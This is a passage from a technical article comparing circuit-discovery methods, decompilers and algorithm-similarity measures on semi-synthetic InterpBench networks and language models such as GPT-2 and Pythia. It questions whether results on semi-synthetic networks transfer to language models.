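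Small gradients cause a different problem for subnetwork probing. The method balances the task loss against a penalty for keeping parts of the network, so when the task gradient is tiny, the penalty can determine which parts are switched off. This may partly correct itself, since switching off an important part makes the answers worse and the gradient larger.

Researchers could test the explanation by stopping training at different levels of accuracy and running plain EAP on each version. If EAP's score fell as the network approached perfect accuracy, its low ranking would reflect how the networks were trained more than the method itself. Language models usually can't predict the next token with certainty, so their loss is rarely this flat.

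### A second comparison with different results

Tan and colleagues reran the same five methods on 15 networks from InterpBench and one they trained themselves, leaving out networks with duplicate circuits. They scored the methods in several ways. In the table, average precision is higher when a method ranks the true edges near the top. Circuit-model distance does not use the true edges. It measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full network's as more edges are kept, so lower is better.

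| Method | Area under ROC curve (median) | Average precision (mean) | Circuit-model distance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Plain EAP is now close to the top in the first column, well ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing. This suggests that near-perfect training doesn't make gradients useless in general, because InterpBench contains only networks with near-perfect scores. The difference may come from the choice of networks or from how the researchers used EAP's estimates. Tan and colleagues used separate validation networks to decide, for each method, whether to rank edges by the raw estimate or by its absolute value. The choice matters because ablating an edge that belongs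 to the circuit can sometimes lower the loss, and a ranking by raw values could put that edge last.

The ranking also depends on which score is used. Plain EAP is third in the first column and last in the third, while the edge version of subnetwork probing rises from fourth to second. ACDC and EAP-IG do well on all three scores.

The order of the methods even depends on how the ROC curve is computed. The first column uses every available threshold. For their main results, Tan and colleagues instead followed the MIB benchmark and used circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a network's edges to all of them. By that measure, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind both of the new methods they proposed. The fixed sizes suit large models better than these small ones, because the median test network has 262 edges and the two smallest sizes come to less than one edge.

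### Does failure here predict failure on language models?

Gupta and colleagues admit that results on their small networks may not represent larger models. But they call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. Defenders of compiled networks make the same argument, and both groups must assume that the test is easier than a language model in every respect that matters to the method.

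The small gradients make that assumption doubtful. A method that fails because a network is unusually certain of its answers could do better on a language model that isn't. For example, a researcher who relied on the first comparison would have abandoned plain EAP, although it ranked edges almost as well as ACDC in the second.

The argument also equates accurate circuits with faithful ones. Tan and colleagues note that part of a network can preserve its behaviour without containing the edges in the answer key. Their results fit this. Edge subnetwork probing ranked the true edges less well than plain EAP, measured by area under the curve, but its circuits preserved the network's behaviour much better. A low score against the key is therefore weak evidence that a method's circuits will be unfaithful on another model.

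A method's failure is more informative when researchers can find its cause. If EAP misses an edge because a head's attention is almost entirely on one position, they can check whether the language model they want to study has equally sharp attention. If it does, they should expect the same error there.

### The same methods on trained language models

The main evidence from language models conflicts with the first InterpBench ranking. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the 2023 paper that introduced plain EAP, reports the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. But Gupta and colleagues note that it relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. The two comparisons differ in both the networks and the reliability of the reference circuits, so the reversal can't be attributed to realism alone.

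MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, comes closer to a direct comparison because it includes both kinds of network. Its circuit-finding part covers one InterpBench network and four other models. In the overall results, attribution patching with integrated gradients does better than the plain version and most other methods, and circuits made of selected edges do better than those made of selected components. Both findings agree with Gupta and colleagues' results on semi-synthetic networks alone. UGS, a method that learns which parts to switch off, also performs well.

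Mueller and colleagues score the InterpBench network by the area under the ROC curve and the other models by circuit-model distance, because only the InterpBench network has a known circuit. On the networks that Tan and colleagues used, the same methods rank differently under these two scores. A change in ranking between the InterpBench network and a language model could therefore come from the score, even if the methods worked equally well on both. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare circuit-model distance on both kinds of network, which is possible because that score doesn't require a known circuit.

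A single InterpBench network is also a small sample. Most methods beat ACDC on only one of the networks, so testing on that network alone could be misleading.

### Decompilers and the weights they learn from

Decompilers are the clearest case of a method fitted to compiled weights, because they learn to translate weights back into programs from thousands of compiled examples. ACDC and EAP don't learn from test models, though clean test models can still mislead researchers about them.

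Thurnherr and Riesen built a decompiler that takes each weight matrix as one token, together with a label for the matrix's shape, position and function, and writes a RASP program piece by piece. They report that it reproduced over 30 per cent of programs exactly and over 70 per cent functionally, but these figures come from different tests. In the first, the decompiler was always given the correct beginning of the program before predicting the next piece. It reproduced 30 per cent of programs exactly, but only 41 per cent of its outputs behaved like the original. In the second, it had to continue from its own output, as it would in practice, and it reproduced 26 per cent of programs exactly and 73 per cent functionally. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a decompiler with access to its earlier output can make later lines consistent with it.

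Matching a program's behaviour may also be easier than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 of their random programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, although only about 5 per cent were exact duplicates. A decompiler can therefore sometimes reproduce the behaviour using the wrong algorithm, a serious weakness in a method meant to reveal the algorithm.

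Baker tested the effect of less tidy weights by training separate decompilers on compiled networks, compressed versions of compiled networks, and semi-synthetic networks. The semi-synthetic networks started from random weights and were trained to reproduce the output of every layer of a compiled one. The table shows the average share of program tokens that each decompiler predicted correctly, and the share of programs for which it got at least a given proportion right.

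| Weights | Tokens correct | At least 50% of program | At least 70% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.0% | 95.4% | 58.4% | 13.3% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 87% | 38% | 5.5% |
| Semi-synthetic | 60.2% | 88.9% | 8.4% | 0.2% |

The decompiler seems less robust than its average score suggests. From compiled to semi-synthetic weights, the average falls by only 13 points, but the share of programs that are at least 70 per cent correct falls from 58 to 8 per cent. About half of a typical program seems easy to predict from any of the three kinds of weights, which would keep the average up. Even on compiled weights, the decompiler got only 0.4 per cent of programs entirely right.

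The weights may not be the only cause of the decline. Baker trained on about 900,000 compiled networks, but only 150,000 compressed and 71,000 semi-synthetic ones, because each of these took minutes to train. The decompilers for these two kinds were also half the size, and the one for compressed networks overfitted badly at first. Baker isn't sure how much of the drop comes from the compression itself. An experiment with 71,000 networks of each kind and decompilers of equal size would be a fairer test.

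These figures also don't show how a decompiler trained on clean weights would do on messier ones, because Baker tested each decompiler on the same kind of weights it was trained on. A simple test would be to rotate the residual stream, which changes the weights but not the computation. A decompiler that had learned to rely on particular coordinates would probably fail. The 2026 method that translates small trained transformers into RASP avoids this problem because it rewrites each network directly instead of learning from compiled examples.

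### A circuit finder that learns from known circuits

Tan and colleagues similarly use semi-synthetic networks to train a method. Their Graph Circuit Learning trains one model on 25 networks with known circuits and applies it to 16 networks it hasn't seen. For every edge, the model receives the signal on a normal input, the signal on an altered input, and the gradient, each described from both ends of the edge. A graph neural network then shares information between related edges before scoring each one.

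Letting edges exchange information seems to help. Without the exchange, the median area under the ROC curve fell from 0.946 to 0.926 in the main evaluation, and from 0.945 to 0.858 with all thresholds and a newly selected version of the model.

However, a high area can hide many mistakes because true edges are rare. Suppose a network has 262 edges, of which 15 form the circuit. A method ranks eight of these first, then 25 wrong edges, and then the other seven true ones. The area is 0.95, although seven of the top 15 edges are wrong. The learned finder's results are similar. When Tan and colleagues allowed it no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.53, meaning about half of the edges it chose were right, while ACDC reached 0.71.

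To keep the finder from succeeding by recognising a circuit from training, Tan and colleagues grouped networks with matching programs or circuits and never split a group between training and testing. But the 25 training networks form only seven such groups, and the test networks come from the same kind of programs and the same training procedure. The finder could therefore have learned what circuits in semi-synthetic networks usually look like, which wouldn't help it with a language model. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic networks for now.

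InterpBench networks, like Tracr's, lack layer normalisation, and this makes it harder to extend the finder to language models. The finder's inputs include the signal that each edge carries, which it calculates by multiplying weight matrices. This calculation is exact only because the networks have no layer normalisation.

The second property is their lack of redundancy. Tan and colleagues let edges exchange information because the importance of one edge can depend on another, as it does when two edges carry the same information. But semi-synthetic training penalises backup components, so these networks give the finder few such cases to learn from, even though the exchange may help more with the redundancy in a language model.

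### From semi-synthetic networks to GPT-2 and Pythia

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* checks a method on semi-synthetic networks and then, unlike most of these comparisons, applies it to language models about which researchers already have some independent evidence. The method estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm or looking for a circuit.

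To compare networks A and B, the method makes altered versions of each by changing components that don't affect the task. It then measures how well a linear map can translate the internal activity of one version into that of another. If A and B use the same algorithm, two versions of A should be no more alike than a version of A and a version of B. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 when this is true and near 0 when versions of the same network are always more alike than versions of different networks.

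For the first test, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high for networks that followed the same program. It also reflected how closely the algorithms were related, averaging 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

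The researchers then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity followed the same pattern, averaging 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers can only guess why.

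This is encouraging, because a method that worked on semi-synthetic networks also gave plausible results on language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. But models in the same family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their internal activity similar even if they use different algorithms. A stronger test of whether congruity depends on the algorithm or the family would use a task that two models from the same family solve differently, or that models from different families solve in the same way.
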